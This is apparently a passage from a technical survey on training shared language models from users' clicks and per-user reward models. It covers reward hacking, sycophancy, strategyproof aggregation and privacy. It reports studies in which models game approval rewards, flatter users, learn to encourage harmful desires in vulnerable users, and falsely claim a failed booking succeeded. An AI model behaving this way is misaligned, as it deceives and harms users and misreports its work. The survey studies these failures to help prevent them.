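
They trained reward models on ranking labels and on yes-or-no labels, then used reinforcement learning to improve the language model. Accuracy in converting keystrokes rose from 81.0% to 82.8% with ranking labels and to 84.6% with yes-or-no labels. On a five-point scale, ratings of suggested sentences rose from 4.38 to 4.40 with ranking labels and to 4.43 with yes-or-no labels. Ratings of rewritten messages, tested only with yes-or-no labels, rose from 4.25 to 4.52.

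The yes-or-no labels combine users' choices by a rule close to taking the maximum, since one person's choice is enough to label a candidate good. Ding and colleagues argue that this suits a keyboard, where most candidates are right in some context and users need only find one. It would suit a shared chatbot less well, because everyone who gets an answer has to read it. The comparison with ranked labels also doesn't isolate the effect of the label type, because the training sets differed in size. For suggested sentences, there were 6.5 million yes-or-no examples and 2.5 million ranked ones. The system pooled users' choices rather than keeping a reward model for each user, and could personalise the results by adding information about the user to the prompt.

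#### Current keyboards

More recent work on next-word prediction still relies on typed text. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that Google had trained all of Gboard's neural next-word models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that the SwiftKey keyboard also trains its language models on users' typing.

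*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses average user reactions to help train an error-correction model. Zhang and colleagues had a large language model invent sentences with errors and their corrections. They then fitted a formula that gives each example a weight between 0.01 and 2, depending on how closely it resembles what people type on phones. They chose the formula's three adjustable numbers so that weighted test scores would predict how often real users clicked on and accepted the corrections of ten earlier models. After training on a mixture that included the weighted examples, the new model improved the main measures in live tests by 2.5% to 7.2%. User reactions helped set the weights, but only as average acceptance rates, which don't show which users liked which corrections.

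*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes moving Gboard's training from phones to secure server hardware. Phones used to train copies of the model and upload the changes. They now upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs running inside that hardware can decrypt. Daly and colleagues report faster training and more accurate keyboard models, with stronger privacy guarantees. The move also removes the limit that training on phones had placed on model size. Since the hardware can run any Python program that the published policy allows, an operator could in principle use it to fit a reward model to each user's clicks and combine the scores there.

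## What happens when user approval is the target

Training on a combined reward makes the shared language model write more of what the reward models predict users will approve of. This can go wrong when a reward model gives high scores to answers its user would reject. It can also go wrong when the reward model correctly predicts that the user will approve of an answer that is bad for them, such as flattery or a confident falsehood. In both cases the score rises while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

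The best evidence comes from companies that trained chatbots on real users' reactions. Meta pooled many users' reactions in both of its projects, and OpenAI hasn't described any per-user reward models. These cases therefore show what happens when approval is the target, but they don't directly test Ana's chain.

### Meta's Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained one reward model, pooled across users, to predict "Love" reactions. Meta chose this signal partly because users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that earns more Love reactions keeps more users.

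The yes-or-no format was not the main weakness. In a side experiment, the researchers took a dataset of pairwise choices, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it yes if it had been preferred. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the pairs. The Love model also predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

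Meta then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in each version, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. During training, the language model wrote four answers per prompt and learned from the best, with a KL penalty. Real users then tried all three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

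| Measure | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | none (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

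The goodbyes came from users' habit of leaving a heart as a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The language model learned to say goodbye because goodbyes scored well. At the highest Love weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

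The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The Love model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it couldn't reward accuracy. A warmer tone may itself do harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

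Meta's researchers judged the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They also suggested, but did not test, counting Love only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye couldn't make up for a useless answer.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a Meta language model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from annotators' pairwise choices. The researchers also trained pooled classifiers to predict users' reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases in these classifiers:

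- Delayed feedback: users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over useful questions.
- Reactions at the end: users tend to click when a conversation closes, which is also when thanks, flattery and good wishes are common.
- Ratios that vary by task: the balance of positive and negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict clicks by recognising the task, without judging the answer.
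- Earlier turns: the classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest answer.

One version, V12, failed in live use. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but another, trained on internal testers' conversations, did so in only 43.7%. Among real users, the breadth of engagement hardly changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the language model towards outputs that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%.

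Because of V12 and the four biases, the user-reaction classifiers were not used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only help rank sampled answers, and the best answers become training examples. Ranking is safer because it can choose only among answers that the language models already write. But V12 doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs feedback, since most of its reward came from annotators.

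A better reward model wouldn't have fixed every problem. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so emojis couldn't earn points. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the language model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update

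On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward or explain how it turned the clicks into a reward. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus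 on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Like the training, the tests before release relied on user approval, which can't show that a model has become too eager for it. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good because those users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results.

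### How strongly people reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that affirming answers increased users' trust. According to the paper, positive feedback can therefore amplify flattery.

People's judgements don't always favour flattery, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three sets of pairwise choices. The gap was 10.6 percentage points for crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, 8.6 for voters on the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 for annotators from five countries in Community Alignment. Agreement is often correct, and the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

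The datasets differed most when agreeing with the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for false agreement therefore depends on who is judging and what task they are given. A developer can't assume that thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback would show the same gaps as these pairwise choices. But even a small gap can matter if the KL penalty is weak.

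### Learning whom to flatter

If only some users reward harmful answers, a language model may learn to recognise those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this by using KTO to train Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In a therapy setting, most users approved of sound advice, but a vulnerable minority approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful desires, such as a wish to use drugs. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while behaving properly with everyone else.

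Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly helped, even when they made up to 75% of it. Williams and colleagues had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which worked better but sometimes backfired. In a ticket-booking setting where the booking tool always failed, a language model trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

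The experiment shows that targeting can happen, but not how often real users give such feedback. The targeting also depended on clues about the user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the language model can't see what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from 0% to 50%.

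The test used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault. Before training, the language model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training raised this figure by three to four percentage points for every 10% of the training population who were validation-seekers. The figure didn't change when training included no such users.

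Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model could still recognise fault. It distinguished at-fault writers from innocent ones as well as before, but it cleared more writers in both groups. Explicitly asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rate at which the model cleared at-fault writers rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who did not.

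When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the language model instead flattered users selectively, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It told at least 96% of writers who asked for validation that they were not at fault, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with most other writers.

These results come from simulated users and mainly one family of language models, but they point to a problem for any shared language model. A model that can't identify the user may give Ana flattery that other users wanted, while one that can may flatter only the people who reward it. Personal information can make a model more flattering even without training on that person's feedback. Across 14 language models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

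### Why several reward models can help

Developers sometimes use an ensemble of reward models to limit over-optimisation. Suppose reward model $i$ gives output $y$ the score

$$r_i(y) = q(y) + c(y) + e_i(y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is that model's own error. Training favours high scores, so it selects outputs with large errors as well as outputs of high quality. Averaging $K$ models divides the variance of their own errors by $K$, but leaves the shared error unchanged.

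For example, suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each reward model's total error also has a standard deviation of 1, and everything follows a normal distribution. The operator keeps the answer with the highest average score:

| Reward | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 2.51 |
| One reward model | 1.77 |
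| Five models with independent errors | 2.29 |
| Five models, half the error variance shared | 1.98 |
| Unlimited models, half the error variance shared | 2.05 |

If the models' errors are independent, five models recover most of what a single model loses. If half of the error variance is shared, an unlimited number of models does almost no better than five.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models, using a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. They combined the models' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. When they picked the best of many samples, the last two, more cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved true quality by up to 70%. In their reinforcement learning tests, the cautious rules always reduced over-optimisation,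 and together with a small KL penalty prevented it.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately as well as fine-tuned separately. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes, such as overrating answers in list form. If every reward model learned from data in which hearts follow goodbyes, they would probably all overrate "bye".

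### Are per-user models an ensemble?

Unlike the models in an ordinary ensemble, each per-user model learns from a different person's clicks, which helps their errors average out. If a thousand models each make an independent error of 0.1 in predicted approval, the error of their average is only about 0.003. An accidental click by one user would hardly affect the shared language model.

The per-user models' errors are unlikely to be independent, however. The models share features and stay close to the population average so that they can learn from few judgements, but this means they also share the mistakes in those features and that average. FedBiscuit's mixed results with several selectors also give little reason to expect that combining models will provide automatic protection.

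The cautious rules cause another problem by treating disagreement between users as a sign of error. In the kettle example, the six-paragraph answer C had the highest mean approval probability. The variance between users was 0.12 for the two-line answer A, 0 for the one-paragraph answer B and 0.06 for C. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.59, so B wins. However, the predictions may all be correct, in which case the rule has only penalised answers on which tastes differ. An operator may want that for fairness, but the disagreement isn't evidence that A and C exploit a flaw.

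To separate the two kinds of disagreement, the operator could train several reward models for each user and apply the penalty only when one user's models disagree with each other. This would multiply the computation required, and it would still miss errors that all of a user's models share.

Combining reward models doesn't help if they predict approval accurately but approval is the wrong target. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, users were told that a booking had succeeded and couldn't see that it had failed. Accurate per-user models would all predict that users approve of this false confirmation.

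### Which biases would per-user models remove?

Per-user models would remove biases that come from comparing different people. Suppose people who use the chatbot for role-play give a thumbs-up to 5% of answers, and everyone else to 1%. A pooled classifier would give higher scores to anything that resembles role-play, even if no individual likes it better. A per-user model is trained only on one person's ratings, so this difference disappears. A pooled model that adjusts for each user's overall thumbs-up rate would have nearly the same effect with fewer resources.

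Most of the biases that Nie and colleagues found also occur within one person's feedback. If Ana ignores clarifying questions and rewards final answers, her reward model will undervalue clarifying questions. If she clicks when she says goodbye, it will overvalue farewells. Her mood in earlier turns will also affect her clicks, and she may click more often during role-play than when she asks for images. Averaging many such models would reproduce the bias found in pooled feedback. Users who don't have these habits would reduce it, but only if they click enough for their models to move away from the population average.

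An operator could instead give the reward model extra inputs, such as an answer's position in the conversation, and hold them constant when scoring new answers. This works for both pooled and per-user models if the data vary enough. If "bye" appears almost only in last messages, it is impossible to tell from the data whether users liked the word or were just leaving.

Per-user models would also learn each person's taste for flattery. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse when developers train separate add-ons to the language model for individual users. Ana's chain instead combines the users' rewards before training the language model, which could weaken the incentive to target a minority.

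Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and would approve of a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and an honest one with probability 0.3. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7. If a vulnerable user's own feedback decides the reward, as in the simulation, the harmful answer scores 0.9 and the honest one 0.3. If the operator instead averages the scores from all users' models, the honest answer scores 0.69 and the harmful one 0.07. The honest answer's advantage depends on the other users' models making sensible predictions about a conversation those users never had. It also disappears if the operator uses each person's own model to choose among drafts.

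The mean offers no such protection when many users reward the same false agreement. Per-user models would at least let the operator measure how common this is. The operator could run each model on conversations with a known verdict, like the Reddit posts, and count how many score the answer that wrongly clears the writer higher. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of users, because it determines how readily the trained model endorses people.

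The operator would then have to decide whether to give those preferences less weight. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that factual accuracy and honesty should be limits that no aggregate of preferences can override. Under that approach, users' approval could determine whether Ana gets two lines or six paragraphs about limescale, but the advice would have to be true in either case.

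## Dishonest feedback and privacy

The earlier sections assume that Ana's clicks reflect what she thinks of each answer. But her clicks also influence what the shared language model writes, so she may get better answers by clicking dishonestly.

In the kettle example, Ana would approve of the two-line answer A with probability 0.90, the one-paragraph answer B with 0.60 and the six-paragraph answer C with 0.45. If everyone clicks honestly and the operator averages the five users' approval probabilities, C beats A by 0.65 to 0.62. Now suppose Ana approves every very short answer and rejects everything else, so her reward model predicts 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The averages become 0.64 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.56 for C, so A wins, and Ana's real chance of liking the winner doubles from 45% to 90%.

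### Averages, medians and caps

Probabilities limit how far Ana can exaggerate, because none can exceed one, but raw scores and weights have no such limit. Suppose the operator combines five users' weights for brevity into one common weight. Ana's true weight is 1, Ben's is 3, and the others have 0, −1 and −2. Ana wants the common weight as close to 1 as possible. She can't enter a false weight directly, but she can produce one by rejecting every long answer, even those she finds acceptable. Her consistent rejections give her a larger fitted weight, as if she felt strongly about brevity.

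| Rule for the common weight | Ana is honest (1) | Ana exaggerates (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Capped pull | 0 | 0.5 |

With the average, Ana gets exactly the weight she wants. The median is the middle of the five weights, and she can move it only by reporting a number below zero, which would move it away from the weight she wants. In the last row, each user pulls the common weight towards their own with a force equal to the distance between the two, capped at 2, and the common weight settles where the pulls balance. Exaggeration still helps Ana a little, but reporting 500 would gain her no more than reporting 5.

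The minimum can be even easier to exploit than the average. Park and colleagues give an example in which one person rates two answers 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else rates them 0.2 and 0.8. The operator takes the lowest rating for each answer and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the first answer 0.33. If that one person reports 0.87 and 0.13 instead, the first answer gets the 0.6 they wanted, no matter how many others there are.

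### When honest yes-or-no answers are best

Honest feedback is always a best strategy when users only sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable and don't care which acceptable output appears, and the operator picks the output with the most approvals. A yes can only help the output that receives it, so Ana has no reason to reject an acceptable output or approve an unacceptable one, whatever the others do.

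The result also holds when the operator trains a language model on the approval share with a KL penalty. Each output then has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. If $G$ is the total weight of the outputs Ana accepts and $H$ is the total weight of the rest, the model gives her an acceptable output with probability $G/(G+H)$. A yes from Ana raises $G$ if it is honest and $H$ if it is dishonest, so only an honest yes makes an acceptable output more likely.

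The argument fails when users have finer preferences than yes or no. Suppose Ana likes A best, finds B acceptable and considers C useless. The other users have given A and B two yeses each, and C one. If Ana honestly approves both A and B, they tie, but if she rejects B, A wins. If the others had instead given B and C two yeses each and A none, she should approve B so that it beats C. Her best threshold for approval therefore depends on the other users' feedback.

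Reward models that generalise create another incentive to lie, even for users who only sort outputs into good and bad. If Ana approves one good six-paragraph answer, her reward model may raise the scores of many bad ones. She might reject the good answer to prevent this.

### The trade-off between honesty and quality

A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule must work for every possible set of rankings and can select at least three outcomes, it is strategyproof only if it always follows one fixed person's ranking.

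In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this theorem to reward learning from pairwise choices. They first showed that users can gain by lying under existing methods. In their example, two users each care about a single, different feature of an output. If the features are brevity and friendliness, the users' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One output has 0.5 points of each feature and the other has 0.75 points of brevity and no friendliness, so the first has the higher total reward across the two users, 1 against 0.75.

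Now suppose the first user pretends to dislike friendliness and reports (1, −1). The first output's total falls to 0.5, so the second output wins with 0.75. The liar's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, the method that protects the worst-off group. In the worst case, one person who exaggerates about a feature that nobody really cares about can destroy almost all the value of a model trained on average reward.

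Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that preventing lies also limits the average reward a method can guarantee. With $k$ users, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. That limit is 20% for five users and 0.1% for a thousand.

A rule that follows one person can choose badly because that person may slightly prefer an output that is worthless to everyone else over one that everybody likes. Picking the person at random doesn't help if each user has a different favourite that is useless to the others, while all of them like the same second choice almost as much as their favourite. These are worst cases, and they don't show that a strategyproof method performs this badly for ordinary users, whose tastes overlap.

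#### A median that makes lying nearly useless

The guarantee improves if the possible outputs have a convenient structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the language model can adjust every feature independently of the others. Their method then works as follows:

1. It fits each user's feature weights to that user's choices and calculates a margin of error.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature.
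3. It trains the model to do well even under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the operator knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a best strategy. The model would push each feature as high or as low as possible, depending only on the sign of the median weight, so the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature. With limited data, errors in the estimates can flip a sign and create a small incentive to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

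$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost average reward} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of choices per user. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are large when a user's choices cover the relevant outputs poorly. For $\kappa$, this includes every output that a lie might lead to, and for $\kappa^*$ only the best ones.

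Quadrupling the number of choices per user halves the possible gain from lying. But the last term grows with the number of users, so with ten times as many users, each must make a hundred times as many choices to keep that term constant. A chatbot whose users give feedback a few times a year is far from meeting these conditions.

The method also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which a chatbot can't do with brevity and completeness. The first term of the loss relies on the median approaching the average as users are added, which doesn't happen in lopsided populations. If 60% of users have a brevity weight of −0.1 and 40% have +1, the median stays at −0.1, although the average is 0.34. The model would then write long answers even though the majority only slightly prefers them. The paper contains only theory, so it doesn't show how the method performs with real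 users.

### Charging users for their influence

Payments are another way around the impossibility. Park and colleagues adapt auction theory's Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm their report does to the others.

Each user reports a probability for every candidate answer. The operator chooses the combined probabilities $p$ with the smallest total distance $d$ from all the reports $P_j$. User $i$ then pays

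$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j,\, p) \;-\; \min_{q} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j,\, q)$$

The first sum measures how far the result is from what the other users reported. The second measures how close to those reports the operator could have come without user $i$.

Take squared difference as the distance, so that the combined probability is the average. Ana wants short answers with probability 0.6, and two other users want them with probability 0.3. The table compares what she can do:

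| Ana's report | Combined probability | Ana's dissatisfaction | Charge | Total cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.113 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

Exaggeration brings the result closer to Ana's wish, but the charge outweighs the benefit. This holds in general because Ana's dissatisfaction plus her charge equals everyone's combined dissatisfaction, including her own, minus an amount she can't influence. If she reports honestly, the operator minimises that combined dissatisfaction.

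Park and colleagues proved that honesty is a best strategy under this rule, and that the result minimises total dissatisfaction. With suitable distance formulas, the mechanism reproduces the family of rules with the adjustable number $\alpha$ described earlier. But the proof assumes that users report probabilities instead of clicking yes or no, that the operator's distance formula correctly measures their dissatisfaction, and that a unit of dissatisfaction is worth a unit of payment. It also considers only one dishonest user at a time, so a group might still gain by coordinating its reports.

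Collecting the charge is the largest practical difficulty. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose it as a tax, or that AI companies could adjust what they pay their labellers. A charge is more plausible for paid labellers than for the public, since most people give no feedback even when it's free. The paper's main experiments test personal and combined reward models but not the payments.

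### One model per user, with a capped pull

Limiting influence doesn't require payments. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, propose a method called Licchavi, which trains a personal model $\theta_u$ for every user together with a common model $\rho$. It minimises

$$\sum_u L(\theta_u \mid D_u) \;+\; w\sum_u \sum_i \sqrt{\delta_u^2 + (\theta_{u,i}-\rho_i)^2}, \qquad \delta_u = \frac{\delta_c}{\sqrt{1+n_u}}$$

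The first part fits each personal model to its user's data $D_u$, and the second ties it to the common model, parameter by parameter. Here $n_u$ is the number of labels from user $u$, and $w$ and $\delta_c$ are settings.

Ben's reward model in an earlier example had a squared penalty that pulled his weights towards the average. If a squared penalty ties personal models to a common one, the pull works in both directions and grows with distance, so one user with an extreme model can drag the common model almost anywhere. With the square root, user $u$'s pull on a parameter at distance $z$ is

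$$w\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{\delta_u^2+z^2}}$$

which never exceeds $w$. With $w = 1$, $\delta_c = 10$ and a distance of one, a user with three labels pulls with a force of 0.20, one with 99 labels with 0.71, and one with 9,999 labels with 0.995. Frequent users therefore count for more, but never for more than one full vote on each parameter.

The cap is also why honesty can be a best strategy. With many labels, a user's pull stays at nearly full strength until the common parameter reaches the value they reported, so the parameter stops there or as close as they can move it. Reporting their true value therefore gives them the best result.

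Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for users who supply enough data, but only if the data affect each parameter separately. When parameters interact, a user can sometimes gain by misreporting one parameter to shift another, and the proof shows that the relative gain then has no general limit. They suggest changing the coordinates for each user to reduce the interaction, but leave open how to calculate the right coordinates efficiently.

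They also tested whether the cap makes the models worse. They fine-tuned the last layer of a small next-word predictor on about 20 million tweets from 100 Twitter users, posted during the 2016 US election, and measured how often the correct next word was among the model's top three predictions. The capped method and the usual squared penalty improved the common model by similar amounts, so the cap reduced accuracy little here. Nobody tried to manipulate the training, so the experiment didn't test whether the cap protects against manipulation.

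#### Tournesol

The public platform Tournesol uses this approach to decide which YouTube videos deserve wider recommendation. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe in *Tournesol* how contributors compare two videos by moving a slider. The designers rejected yes-or-no marks because videos deserve recommendation to different degrees. They also avoided rating scales, since a strict reviewer and a lenient one might give the same video different numbers. The original system learned a score for each pair of contributor and video, and used a version of Licchavi to combine the scores.

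*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the system that has run the platform since September 2023. It still fits a separate preference model to each contributor and limits each one's influence on the common scores. To put the models on one scale, it takes up to 100 active, trusted contributors as a reference group and adjusts everyone else's scores to match theirs. This makes strict and lenient users easier to compare, but the common scale then depends on the reference group.

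### Unreliable users and dissenters

Someone can get around a cap on each user's influence by opening many accounts, and the cap gives a careless clicker the same maximum influence as a careful one. Operators may want to give less weight to unreliable users, as the early experiment with noisy clicks suggested, but it is hard to measure reliability without penalising people who simply disagree.

Suppose 80 of 100 users want short answers and 20 want long ones. Half the test outputs contain an obvious error, which everyone rejects, and the others differ only in length. A user who likes long answers agrees with the majority half the time, and so does someone who clicks at random. If the operator measures reliability by agreement with the majority, both get the same low weight, and the shared language model moves further towards short answers.

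Farhadkhani and colleagues similarly object that discarding outliers can silence minorities in a political dispute. Methods that discard outliers also usually assume that most users are honest, which may be false if many people have something to gain.

Per-user reward models allow a better test. The operator can fit Ana's model to some of her clicks and check whether it predicts the rest, which helps distinguish a dissenter with stable tastes from someone who clicks at random. The model must also beat a constant guess, because someone who always says yes is perfectly predictable without revealing any taste. This test can detect careless feedback but not reliably detect dishonesty, because a determined liar can be as consistent as an honest dissenter.

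Solidago instead bases trust on identity. A contributor with an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as that of the World Health Organization, starts with full trust. Contributors can also vouch for each other. Trust weakens as it passes from one person to the next, and Solidago limits how much trust one person's vouches can add to the whole network. With Tournesol's settings, the limit is four times that person's own trust.

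Accounts without trust still get a small vote. For each video, the system gives insufficiently trusted accounts a combined extra voting power of at most two votes plus 10% of the total trust of those who rated it. If 30 fully trusted people rate a video publicly, the limit is five votes, so a hundred fake accounts would get 0.05 votes each and a thousand would get 0.005 each.

This rule doesn't penalise disagreement, since a trusted dissenter has a full vote. But an honest newcomer whom nobody has vouched for has no more influence than a fake account. That may exclude people outside the networks where the project began. The system also can't stop trusted people from lying.

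### What a reward model reveals about its user

Anyone who has Ana's reward model can predict her reaction to texts she has never seen, including political or medical ones. So keeping her clicks on her phone gives her only limited protection if the phone sends out the model.

Scores can reveal as much as parameters. If all users share the same features, each score gives one equation for Ana's weights. With six features, her scores for six suitably different outputs determine all her weights. A yes or no reveals less, but training may require thousands of them. Removing Ana's name doesn't solve the problem. *On Content-Based Recommendation and User Privacy in Social-Tagging Systems* (2016) warns that an attacker may be able to use the content people label to build profiles of them, link those profiles to related posts on other platforms, and so discover who they are.

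Tournesol lets contributors choose whether to make their judgments public. Hoang and colleagues give the example of someone who might face retaliation for supporting a video that criticises their government or employer. Private judgments still influence the common score, but with half the normal weight, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation.

Even the common score can reveal one user's private judgment. If nine users' scores for an answer average 0.60 and the average rises to 0.63 after Ana joins, her score must be $10 \times 0.63 - 9 \times 0.60 = 0.9$.

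#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of users' numbers without learning any of the numbers. In the basic version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number. One device adds it to its report and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third user have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Ana and Ben share the random number 7, Ana and the third user share 4, and Ben and the third user share 2. The devices send:

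- Ana: $3 + 7 + 4 = 14$
- Ben: $1 - 7 + 2 = -4$
- Third user: $-2 - 4 - 2 = -8$

The reports add up to 2, the correct total. Practical versions use very large random numbers and can recover when a phone disconnects.

The method suits averages of parameters, scores or votes. It also works for the product of approval probabilities, since the devices can send logarithms. The median, the minimum and any check for abnormal reports are harder because they depend on individual values. If Ana sends 5,000 instead of 3, the operator sees only a strange total. Her device could apply a cap before hiding its score, but a dishonest user could alter the device's software. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a hidden number lies within an allowed range, but they require extra computation. For a vote, the proof only has to show that the number is zero or one.

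Hiding individual scores also hides who disagrees, but the operator can still learn how much users disagree. Each device can send the square of its score along with the score. For the kettle answer A, the five probabilities have an average of 0.62 and their squares an average of 0.502. The variance is then $0.502 - 0.62^2 \approx 0.12$, which shows that users are divided over A but doesn't reveal who likes it. These two averages can't show whether the disagreement comes from a real minority or from fake accounts.

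#### Differential privacy

A method $M$ satisfies differential privacy, the limit on disclosure that Google applies to its keyboard models, at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. Operators usually achieve this by capping each user's contribution and adding random noise to the total.

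For a count of yeses, $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 yeses. Among 1,000 users, this noise changes the approval share by about 0.14 percentage points. Among five users, the change is about 28 points, far more than the three points between answers A and C.

The noise needed to protect privacy grows quickly when users score many outputs. If training needs approval shares for 10,000 outputs and $\varepsilon$ must stay at 1 in total, the simplest method adds noise of about 14,000 yeses per output, although only 1,000 people are voting. Better methods reduce this to a few hundred by allowing a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, but that is still too much. The operator could instead train one combined reward model with differential privacy and use it as often as necessary, because later uses of a protected result reveal nothing more about the users' data.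 However, the operator would lose the separate scores that show disagreement.

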